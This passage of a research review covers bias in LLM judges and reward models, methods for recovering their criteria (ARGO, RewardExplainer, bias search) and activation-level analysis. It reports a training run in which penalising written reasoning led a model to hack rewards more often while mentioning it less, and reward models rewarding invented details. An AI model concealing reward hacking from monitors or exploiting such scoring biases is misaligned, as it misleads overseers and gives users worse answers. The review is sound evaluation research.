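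A direct test of telling judges to ignore the labels would run each labelled pair four times, with the labels in both orders, and with and without the instruction. If the labels shift a judge's choices by 30 points without the instruction and 3 points with it, the instruction mostly works. If the shift becomes −10, the judge has overcorrected and now prefers the answers labelled as being from 1950. The researchers would also have to check that the judge still chose the better answer as often as before. They would need to keep counting how often it mentioned the labels too, because the instruction might make it stop mentioning a label that still affects its verdict.

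A ban would probably work only partly, since most verdicts stayed the same when Alloula and colleagues redefined "unsafe" in the prompt.

A developer can more reliably keep labels like these, such as an author's name, from influencing the judge by deleting them before it reads the answers. This doesn't help when the forbidden feature is part of the answer, as with a confident tone, or when the writing reveals something about the author.

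### JudgeBiasBench

A developer can also train a judge to resist forbidden features. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried this and built a test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases and 18 scorers. Eleven of the scorers are judge models and seven are reward models. The test starts with pairs of answers that people have already ranked. For most of the biases, a language model rewrites the worse answer to add an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, and removes that feature from the better one. The bias sensitivity rate is

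(verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it) ÷ (verdicts that were right before the change).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 3,777 of the original pairs and wrong on 384 of those after the change, so its rate was 10.2%. The rate was 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 12.3% for o4-mini and 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some judges trained specifically for evaluation did worse than general models, including Prometheus at 42.4%.

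Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to their ability to reason. But Kimi K2, a large model that doesn't write out extended reasoning before answering, scored 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini. Greater general ability might therefore explain much of their low rates.

The rate also counts only verdicts that changed from right to wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 291 wrong verdicts, so its overall accuracy fell by just 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by about 22 points, because 1,087 of its verdicts became wrong and only 118 became right. These net figures may make the judges look better than they are, because the researchers discarded many of the rewritten pairs on which a strong model disagreed with the human ranking, and the remaining pairs were probably easier than average.

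In the test most like the hidden labels, the prompt includes an irrelevant statement, outside the answers, that a large majority of people prefer the worse answer. This reversed 8.8% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, 15.1% of DeepSeek-R1's and 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. All three are reasoning models.

JudgeBiasBench also seems to contradict the finding that gender hardly matters, but its test doesn't isolate gender. When the better answer began with a statement such as "I am a woman", the same three judges reversed between 9% and 19% of their correct verdicts, and the reward models between 15% and 35%. Statements about race reversed up to 55% of one reward model's correct verdicts. Only the better answer received such a statement, so a scorer may have penalised it for opening with an irrelevant remark. Swapping "woman" for "man" would separate that explanation from gender bias, as the hidden-label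 design does.

To train a more resistant judge, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers with attractive features and added them to ordinary comparisons. They then trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts in the required format. Its bias sensitivity fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the added examples reduced it only to 20.7%, so the examples account for much of the improvement. Using too many of them lowered the judge's general accuracy.

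Training may not have taught the judge to ignore irrelevant features, though. Its accuracy barely changed on the original pairs, from 71.8% to 72.1%, but rose from 61.4% to 77.4% on the altered ones, so it now did better with irrelevant features added. The easier pairs could account for some of this. But the added features usually accompanied the worse answer, both in training and in the test, so the judge could have learned to treat a confident tone as a sign of error. That would still break a rule against considering tone, much as some reward models went from favouring long answers to penalising them. Adding the features to the better answer would test for this.

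JudgeBiasBench and the study by Gao and colleagues show that newer judges can resist some biases better. Neither recorded whether judges mentioned the added features, so they don't show that newer judges' explanations are more faithful.

### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who reads a judge's explanations might want to penalise it for mentioning a forbidden reason. The closest evidence on what would happen comes from a trained model that was not a judge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from the company's production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking had reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

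During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

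If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though the model was hacking more often. One reason OpenAI didn't directly train the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard was to keep it useful for monitoring.

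It was one small run, and a judge comparing two answers has a different task from a model looking for shortcuts. But a judge would have the same incentive. Penalizing explanations that mention an author's education rewards the judge for leaving it out, whether or not education still affects the verdict. For Qwen3, the penalty could remove the only visible sign that the label mattered. Claude 3 Haiku almost never mentioned education, so there would have been almost nothing to penalize.

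Rewarding the verdict avoids this problem. A developer can run the judge with the labels in both orders and reward it only when it chooses the better answer both times. Because the reward doesn't depend on the explanation, training doesn't push the judge to make its explanation look unbiased. The method covers only the features that someone thinks to swap. Researchers with access to a judge's internal activations can also look there for signs of bias.

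## ARGO and RewardExplainer: recovering a reward model's criteria from its scores

A reward model outputs scores without reasons, but researchers can infer its criteria from those scores. OpenAI's ARGO, published in March 2026, searches for one rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences across a dataset. RewardExplainer, published in September 2026, proposes reasons for individual preferences and tests each reason by editing the answers.

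### Fitting a rubric to a reward model

ARGO stands for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. Sodhi and colleagues start with prompts that each have two answers. The reward model's scores give a probability p that it prefers the first answer. A judge model with a candidate rubric in its prompt gives its own probability, q. If the rubric describes the reward model well, q should be close to p. ARGO measures the mismatch with the KL divergence, which for a choice between two answers is

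p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The mismatch is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, the mismatch is 0.04 for a judge at 0.8, 0.37 for a judge at 0.5, and 1.76 for a judge at 0.1. Near-ties add little even when the judge picks the other answer. With the reward model at 0.55 and the judge at 0.45, the mismatch is only 0.02.

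Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of rubrics, choosing both the criteria and the scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writing model's prompt to reflect what worked.

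Only the writing model learns. The reward model and the judge stay fixed throughout.

### What the rubrics contained

OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models, each trained on a different group's preferences. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

Population A's rubric put relevance first, concrete output such as code, lists or names second, and accuracy fourth of eight categories. Concrete output was "highly valued even if" it contained "minor inaccuracies". The rubric also favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming it in a confident tone, and warned that the reward model might penalise a refusal to guess. Sodhi and colleagues note that training on such preferences could teach a model to flatter its users, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did.

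Population B's rubric rewarded answers that did exactly what the user requested, with few extras, and ranked accuracy second of six criteria. It penalised invented details and false claims of having acted, such as "email sent", and favoured refusals under 60 words. The two groups also rated different prompts and answers, so the rubrics differ not only because of the raters' preferences. Scoring one set of answers with both reward models would separate the two causes.

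A third reward model was trained on people's comparisons of how web pages look. Its rubrics gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one comparison, it preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. The raters were comparing appearance, so the model may have learned what it should have. The rubrics are still a useful warning against treating the score as a measure of overall quality.

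For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the raters' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the raters' choices, giving the search a cleaner signal. They do not specify whether both figures use the same test labels. If each kind of rubric was tested on the kind of label it was fitted to, some of the gap would reflect the greater noise in the raters' labels.

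### Rubrics that leave the weighing to the judge

Population B's rubrics changed form during training. In the first 200 steps, many used gates, which cap a score when some condition holds. For example, an invented citation limited the overall score to 3. Rubrics from the next 400 steps used percentages, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. After step 600, most gates and weights disappeared, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. Accuracy rose sharply at both transitions.

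Sodhi and colleagues explain that gates are brittle and easy to misapply, so simpler rubrics generalise better. That fits the results of Gunjal and colleagues, whose implicit aggregation also beat a fixed sum. Gates may also describe a reward model badly, because a network's score usually depends on many features at once and seldom has a hard cap.

The judge may already weigh the criteria much as the reward model does, and this is the explanation that should worry an auditor most. Language models also learn from human preferences, so a judge may have its own way of trading accuracy against fluency, and an instruction to give accuracy 20% of the weight would pull it away from the reward model. If so, the rubrics improved partly because they specified less, and part of the description is now in the judge's parameters instead of the text.

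The later rubric lists both factual integrity and naturalness as criteria, but it doesn't show which of two answers wins when the more fluent one contains a mistake. A reader has to run the judge to find out. ARGO is meant to make an opaque scorer readable, but here its account of the scorer's trade-offs depends on how a second model, the judge, makes them.

The published rubrics differ in many ways besides their gates and weights, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right. A better experiment would keep the criteria fixed and remove only the weights, then repeat the test with a different judge. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that the same principles can work for one judge and not another in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method that compresses a set of preferences into a few principles. They reversed the human choices in a dataset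 and recovered principles for the reversed version. With those principles, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% to 66%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often the judge would agree with the reward model without a rubric, so the 76% accuracy is hard to interpret. If the judge alone agreed 70% of the time, the rubric would add only six points. Findeis and colleagues did run this comparison, and GPT-4o agreed with the original human choices about as often without the recovered principles as with them. ARGO's accuracy rose during training, so the wording of its rubrics matters, but the early rubrics may have been worse than having no rubric.

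A rubric can match all of a reward model's verdicts and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Suppose a reward model responds only to length, and in every pair the answer with more concrete examples is also longer. A rubric that rewards concrete examples would match every verdict, even though the examples had no effect on the scores. Similarly, "concrete deliverables" in Population A's rubric could partly be a proxy for length or list formatting.

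Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can reproduce every decision a model makes and still mislead people about the model. This happens when permitted features carry enough information to reconstruct forbidden ones. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then constructed an explanation that left both out and used features such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation as after seeing the model's actual rules.

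Unlike Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation, ARGO's rubrics are not designed to mislead. But ARGO selects them for agreement, which can be just as high for a proxy as for the actual reason. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit, since several sets of principles may explain the data equally well and people may have used none of them.

A readable description also leaves something out. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to describe the differences between two answers with a few readable features, such as "uses emojis", and used the features to predict people's choices in seven datasets. On average, the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The other third may include considerations that the features missed or that no short phrase describes. For instance, Fein and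 colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to the styles of particular language models, which would be hard to write down as a criterion.

### Testing a reason in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual tests to separate the reasons for a reward model's scores from descriptions that merely fit them. A small language model, the explainer, takes two answers and the reward model's ranking of them, and proposes reasons why one scored higher. For each reason, another language model adds the feature that the reason describes to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reward model then scores both edited answers. A reason passes if adding the feature raises the lower-scoring answer's score and removing it lowers the higher-scoring one's.

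The explainer first learns to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and training makes it more likely to write reasons that pass both tests and less likely to write ones that fail. After that, it can explain a new pair without any editing. The table shows the share of reasons that passed both tests when a 4-billion-parameter explainer wrote three reasons for each of 300 new pairs.

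| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The explainer's entire advantage over GPT-4o came from the second stage, so it learned something from the reward model's feedback that was missing from GPT-4o's guesses. Still, most reasons failed at least one test, even though any change in the right direction counts, however small. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a meaningless reason would pass both tests a quarter of the time. An older method, which chooses from a fixed list of attributes, passed 21.1% of the time on FsfairX.

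He and colleagues also asked a judge to guess, from a single reason, which answer the reward model had preferred. With the trained explainer's reasons for FsfairX, the judge was right 91.6% of the time, yet those reasons passed the edit tests only about half the time. Some of the failures must come from clumsy edits, but the gap is good evidence that a description can fit a reward model's choices without naming what affects its scores.

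In one published example, the prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the answer is −1. RM-Mistral gave 4.8 to a wrong answer that worked step by step to v = 24, and 2.4 to another wrong answer that simply stated v = 4. The explainer proposed that the reward model favoured step-by-step solutions. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6, so the model rewarded steps even when they led to a wrong result.

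### What else a rewrite changes

An edit test is less informative when the edit changes more than the feature being tested. In another published example, someone asked why cattle can fly, and the explainer generated the hypothesis that the reward model scores responses higher when they answer directly before giving any background. To remove this feature, the editor moved "cattle cannot fly" after the anatomical explanation, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The facts stayed the same, so this is a fairly good test of whether their order matters. To add the feature, the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled answer that suggested cattle have wings. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the edit had made the answer clearer and more accurate as well as more direct.

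Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how badly such side effects can distort a result. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. In one example, FsfairX's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

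Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, reversing the intended change, and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score remained at −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. The method assumes that the editor makes the same incidental changes in both directions and that these changes have an additive effect on the score.

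RewardExplainer's two-way test gives some protection against score changes caused by the rewriting itself, though it doesn't compare rewrites with each other. Suppose every rewrite also tidies the text, which adds 2 points. An irrelevant reason passes the addition test because the loser's score rises by 2, but it fails the removal test because the winner's score also rises by 2. A good reason can also fail the removal test. If the feature is worth 1 point, removing it changes the winner's score by −1 + 2, so the score rises instead of falling. Comparing two rewrites would give the correct value of 1 because the 2 points from tidying would cancel.

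Neither approach deals with side effects that reverse when the edit is reversed. Adding steps to a solution makes it longer, and removing them makes it shorter. If the reward model responds only to length, "step-by-step" passes both tests. Detecting this requires another edit that adds the same number of words but no steps. He and colleagues limit side effects by pointing the editor to short phrases that show the feature. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but a small change that they rate as harmless can still affect a reward model's score.

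When Reber and colleagues applied their correction to well-known reward models, much of the apparent preference for length disappeared, because it had come largely from comparing long answers with short ones that also differed in other ways. They also found that a reward model whose developers had tried to remove FsfairX's biases had improved less on length than simple comparisons suggested, and may have started to penalise complexity.

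### Searching for biases nobody has listed

ARGO's objective is an average over ordinary answers, so a preference that rarely affects them adds little to a rubric's score. Yet reinforcement learning may train a model to exploit that preference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for such preferences directly. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that may raise the score. The researchers test each suggestion on pairs of edited answers, keep the most promising, and have a language model write variations of them. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score while Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the version without it.

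They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time. The strangest finding was that triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, even though Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The search got there from a typo in one sampled answer. It first tested "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the score by 0.40. It then tried variations, starting with repeated words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and then extra spacing between words, which raised it by 0.91 and led to the test of triple spaces.

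A more worrying finding involved questions about plausible events that never happened. The search suggested that the reward model scored responses higher when they included a short quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected that the preference was broader, so they tested invented details in general. These raised the score by an average of 2.52, though Claude preferred the version with them in only 16% of comparisons. The original description was accurate but too narrow, so a developer who banned made-up quotations would have missed most of the problem.

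The final tests used editors from three companies to reduce side effects. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up for both the reward model and Claude on new prompts. The search found candidates in only seven of 20 topics, and some preferences depended on the topic. For instance, the reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mix of prompts. ARGO's single rubric for a whole domain could easily miss such a preference by averaging across topics.

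The method needs only the reward model's inputs and scores, so an outsider can use it on any reward model that the developer makes available. However, it can miss biases, because its first suggestions come from features that appear in the sampled answers and it doesn't count a preference as a bias if Claude shares it. Finding a bias also doesn't show that training will pass it on to a language model. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model might never write triple spaces during training, and so never receive the reward for them.

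### Correcting the reward model

He and colleagues also used their explainer to repair reward models. For each model, they took cases where it had disagreed with a human choice and looked for reasons that passed both edit tests. For RM-Mistral, this produced six suspected biases, including padding, polished language and stronger wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". They inserted these features into answers that people had rejected, checked that the preferred answer was still better, and trained the reward model to rank it higher. They trained a control version on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

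| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

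The control, which used only ordinary data, produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, it produced at most a third of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, so the recovered reasons were useful there. Skywork, which was the most resistant at the start, barely changed. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general accuracy, rose or fell by less than 2 points.

Like the judge that Zhou and colleagues trained, these reward models may have learned to penalise the suspect features instead of ignoring them, because the features always appeared in the worse answer. That would be a particular problem for one of the six features, "credibility through quantified uncertainty". An invented confidence range deserves no credit, but penalising every stated range would discourage honest ones too.

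### Whether editing the description changes behaviour

A developer who finds the phrase "even if minor inaccuracies" in a recovered rubric will want to delete it. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such an edit would change the behaviour of a model trained with the rubric. Deleting the phrase does not change the original reward model. If the developer instead trains against a judge that uses the edited rubric, the judge may still fail to penalise inaccuracies, either by default or because the rubric favours confident answers.

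In a somewhat encouraging experiment with a related method, acting on a recovered preference clearly changed a reward model. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, strongly disfavoured refusals and often chose harmful content instead. The researchers reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test where guessing would score 25% rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not suffer. The researchers did not train a language model with this reward model.

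Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, trained a model using extracted rules. They had a reasoning model explain 256 preferences, extracted rules from its explanations, and added the share of rules that an answer satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score. The resulting model won 21.6% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4, compared with 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. The rules came from preference labels instead of a reward model's scores, and the researchers added their own requirement to the checking prompt that every answer be concise. The result shows that extracted rules can improve training, but not that deleting one rule removes the behaviour it describes.

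Sodhi and colleagues propose testing this directly by editing a rubric, training a model against it and measuring how that model behaves. The comparison would need at least three models: one trained with the original reward model, one with the recovered rubric and one with the edited rubric. At 76% agreement, replacing the reward model with the recovered rubric reverses about a quarter of its preferences before any edit is made. Without the model trained on the recovered rubric, a developer could mistake the effects of that replacement for the effects of the edit.

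## Inside the Unfair Judge: finding forbidden reasons in a judge's activations

ARGO and RewardExplainer infer a scorer's reasons from its inputs and outputs. Someone who has a judge model's weights can also examine what it computes in between. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven biases this way and found internal patterns they could use to lower or restore a judge's scores without changing the text it read.

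### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the next layer takes them as input. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The last token's activations matter most here because the model computes the score from them.

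A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. Researchers can read a signal by measuring how far an activation lies along a direction. They can also add the pattern while the model is running and let the remaining layers finish the computation, a technique called steering. For an activation h, a direction v and a strength α, the new activation is

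h′ = h + αv.

Reading activations shows that information is present in them, while steering tests whether changing them changes the output. Suppose a judge had only two activations, and its later layers used the first as the score and ignored the second. An answer produces the activations (6, 0). Adding a note that most reviewers disliked the answer changes them to (4, 3). The second number shows whether the note is present but has no effect on the score. The direction from the first point to the second is (−2, 3). Adding it to the original answer's activations lowers the score from 6 to 4, and subtracting it from the altered answer's activations raises the score back to 6.

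Now suppose another answer contains a factual error and gives (4, 0). Subtracting the same direction raises its score to 6 as well. Steering can therefore work in both directions and still fail to separate a forbidden reason from a permitted one.

### Seven changes to an answer

Xu and colleagues took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and collected answers from six models. They altered each answer in seven ways, each of which had an unfavourable and a favourable version. The table gives the average effect on Llama-3.1-8B's score, which runs from 1 to 10 and averaged 5.84 for unaltered answers.

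| Subject | Unfavourable version | Effect | Favourable version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | Few rated it highly | −1.56 | Most rated it highly | −0.46 |
| Author's identity | "a known extremist" | −0.94 | "an LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 |
| Citations | "citation needed" markers | −0.79 | Academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| Length | Shorter wording | −0.60 | Longer wording | +0.16 |
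| Editing | "raw AI output" | −0.57 | "carefully revised" | +0.77 |
| Source | "GPT-2" label | −0.38 | "GPT-4" label | +0.01 |
| Tone | Emotional | −0.07 | Scholarly | +0.17 |

The judge penalised unfavourable signals much more than it rewarded favourable ones, and even praise from other reviewers lowered the score. All seven judges in the study penalised the unfavourable versions. The average penalty was 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

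It is less clear whether these were all forbidden reasons. Human raters considered the altered answers about as good as the originals for the six subjects tested. But they compared the two versions side by side and could see that the answer was the same, whereas the judge scored each version alone. The published judge prompts also have a slot for the answer but not the question, although the paper's formal description includes both. If the judge never received the question, it could not check the answer, and other reviewers' opinions would be some of the best evidence it had.

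### Extracting a direction

Xu and colleagues recorded the judge's activations just before it scored each altered answer and subtracted the activations for the original answer. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points in the expected direction, reasoning that the other pairs showed no failure to explain. They then summarised the differences, for instance with an average that resists outliers. Alternatively, they trained a classifier to separate original answers from strongly displaced altered ones and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

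Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for directions at right angles. The directions from the averaging methods had cosines of 0.55 to 0.65 with those from the classifiers. Random directions in so many dimensions have cosines close to zero, so the agreement is not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so the direction found for a bias depends a lot on the method used to estimate it.

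One direction also doesn't capture a whole bias. At layer 25, the main axis accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, depending on the bias, and the first five axes out of 4,096 accounted for 83% to 89%.

The researchers tested whether the biases share this small space by steering the judge with the direction for one bias and then with those for others. The table shows how many points the distribution of scores moved.

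| Bias | Its own direction | Other biases' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Lack of editing | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The biases evidently overlap, but each also has a component of its own. The overlap is hard to interpret because all four biases lower scores, and the researchers built the directions from pairs with large score drops. The shared part could therefore be a general signal of low quality, like the first number in the example above. Comparing these directions with one built from answers with real factual errors would help settle this.

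Research on reward models suggests that the problem is real. Fein and colleagues edited a reward model's activations to try to remove its preference for agreeing with users. They could not reduce its preference for agreeing with users' mistakes without also reducing it when users were right, or causing other harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the signs of exploiting length and sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's activations. A model trained to exploit one of these biases also exploited the other more.

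### Steering in both directions

Adding a bias direction to the activations for unaltered answers lowered their scores, as the table shows. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, which is good evidence that the bias directions specifically affect the score.

However, the steering was often stronger than the bias it was meant to imitate. Steering along the direction for other reviewers moved scores by 3.43 points, while adding an actual note moved them by 1.66. The researchers had chosen the strength that moved scores furthest while keeping nearly all outputs valid and limiting changes in the answers' ranking. Steering this strong may put the judge into a state that no real text would produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks for this by repeating the steering at the size of a naturally occurring change.

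Subtracting a direction from the judge's activations partly undid the bias. For altered answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points, it closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the original and altered answers' scores across the three biases tested. It closed 45% to 54% when Xu and colleagues estimated the directions on some of these answers and tested them on others. Having a language model rewrite the answers to remove the cue closed only 9% to 15%.

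The rewriting did suspiciously badly, given that for two of the three biases, deleting the added note would restore the original answer word for word and close the gap completely. Xu and colleagues reply that a developer wouldn't know which answers had been altered, but their steering also used a separate direction for each bias. They present steering as a test of causation, not a repair. That seems right, because these tests don't show how steering affects answers that deserve low scores. All the steering results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

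### Predicting which scores will fall

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict when an alteration would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Their predictor measures how far the judge's activations lie along the bias directions at each layer and combines the measurements with a simple formula fitted to past cases. They report its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen degraded score as more likely to be degraded than a randomly chosen fair one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

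The predictor had an AUC of 0.82 on questions from three benchmarks not used to fit it: SocialMaze (social reasoning), BBQ (stereotypes) and GPQA (difficult science). GPT-4o-mini, which read the answers but had no access to the activations, scored 0.62. Holding out other sets of three benchmarks gave the predictor an AUC between 0.80 and 0.83. A more complex predictor did better on familiar benchmarks, at 0.90, but fell to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones.

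The comparison favours the activations, because the predictor had learned from thousands of this judge's scores, while GPT-4o-mini received no examples. The test used new questions but the same seven kinds of alteration as the training data. A detector that only recognised the kind of alteration would beat guessing, since notes about other reviewers lowered scores by an average of 1.56 points and an emotional tone by only 0.07. A text classifier trained on the same outcomes would be a fairer comparison.

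The researchers could also detect from the judge's activations whether an answer had been altered at all, with an AUC of 0.97, even though many alterations did not lower the score. Finding the author's identity in a judge's activations therefore shows very little about whether identity affects the judge's scores.

### One evaluation, several output formats

A judge may use different internal components for different kinds of verdict. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the same question required a yes or no.

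The researchers examined Gemma-3 (12B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, ranging from judging grammar to comparing chatbot answers. For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings and estimated which internal connections accounted for the difference. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

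The circuits for ratings and for yes-or-no labels shared components in the middle and later layers. Feldhus and colleagues call these shared components the Latent Evaluator. Other components, mostly near the end of the model, turned its result into a rating or a label. To test this account, the researchers copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that earned the top rating into one that would normally get a negative label. Qwen2.5-7B's label then became positive at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks.

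In the other models, the transfer changed fewer than half of the labels in 16 of the 24 combinations with results. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this mainly to the output components, but acknowledge that the shared pattern might depend on the format in these cases. Their account is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5-7B but less certain for the other models.

The shared part also isn't always used only for judging. Disabling it in Gemma-3-12B cut the model's accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while disabling the same number of random components cut it to about 56%. An auditor can't assume that a component found in a judge circuit is used only for judging, or that a test with yes-or-no verdicts covers the ten-point scores a developer uses in training.

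In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how a permitted reason reaches the rating. They planted errors such as swapped names in news summaries and had two specialised judges, Themis and Prometheus, rate the summaries. Early layers registered the error at the altered word, middle layers passed the information to the last token, and the rating became readable around layer 25 or 26 of 32. They analysed only summaries whose rating changed, so the results show how an error lowers a rating but not how often judges miss one.

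### Information missing from the verdict

Two later studies found that a judge's activations can predict human judgments better than its own verdicts do. Both trained probes, like the one Xie and colleagues used for rubric grading, to predict human labels from the activations.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges from 21 families, including Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1. The judges compared pairs of answers from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Averaged over both orders of the answers, their verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Probes on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

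Length could explain some of this, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes therefore kept a little over half of their lead over guessing.

The study also tested an instruction to ignore length and position. Across six judges and four benchmarks, the instruction raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%. This was not much better than the 60.0% from a simple correction, averaging over both orders of the answers without the instruction. Probes reached 68.2%.

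In a separate experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction representing length from the judges' activations. The measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, leaving a slight bias in the opposite direction. Yet the judges agreed with people no more often than before, so removing this forbidden reason did not make them respond better to permitted reasons.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B as the models graded 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The team broke the models' activations into features, each active for only some inputs, and selected a few dozen that tracked expert ratings. Probes on these features agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did in seven of eight cases. For fluency, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.42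 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen.

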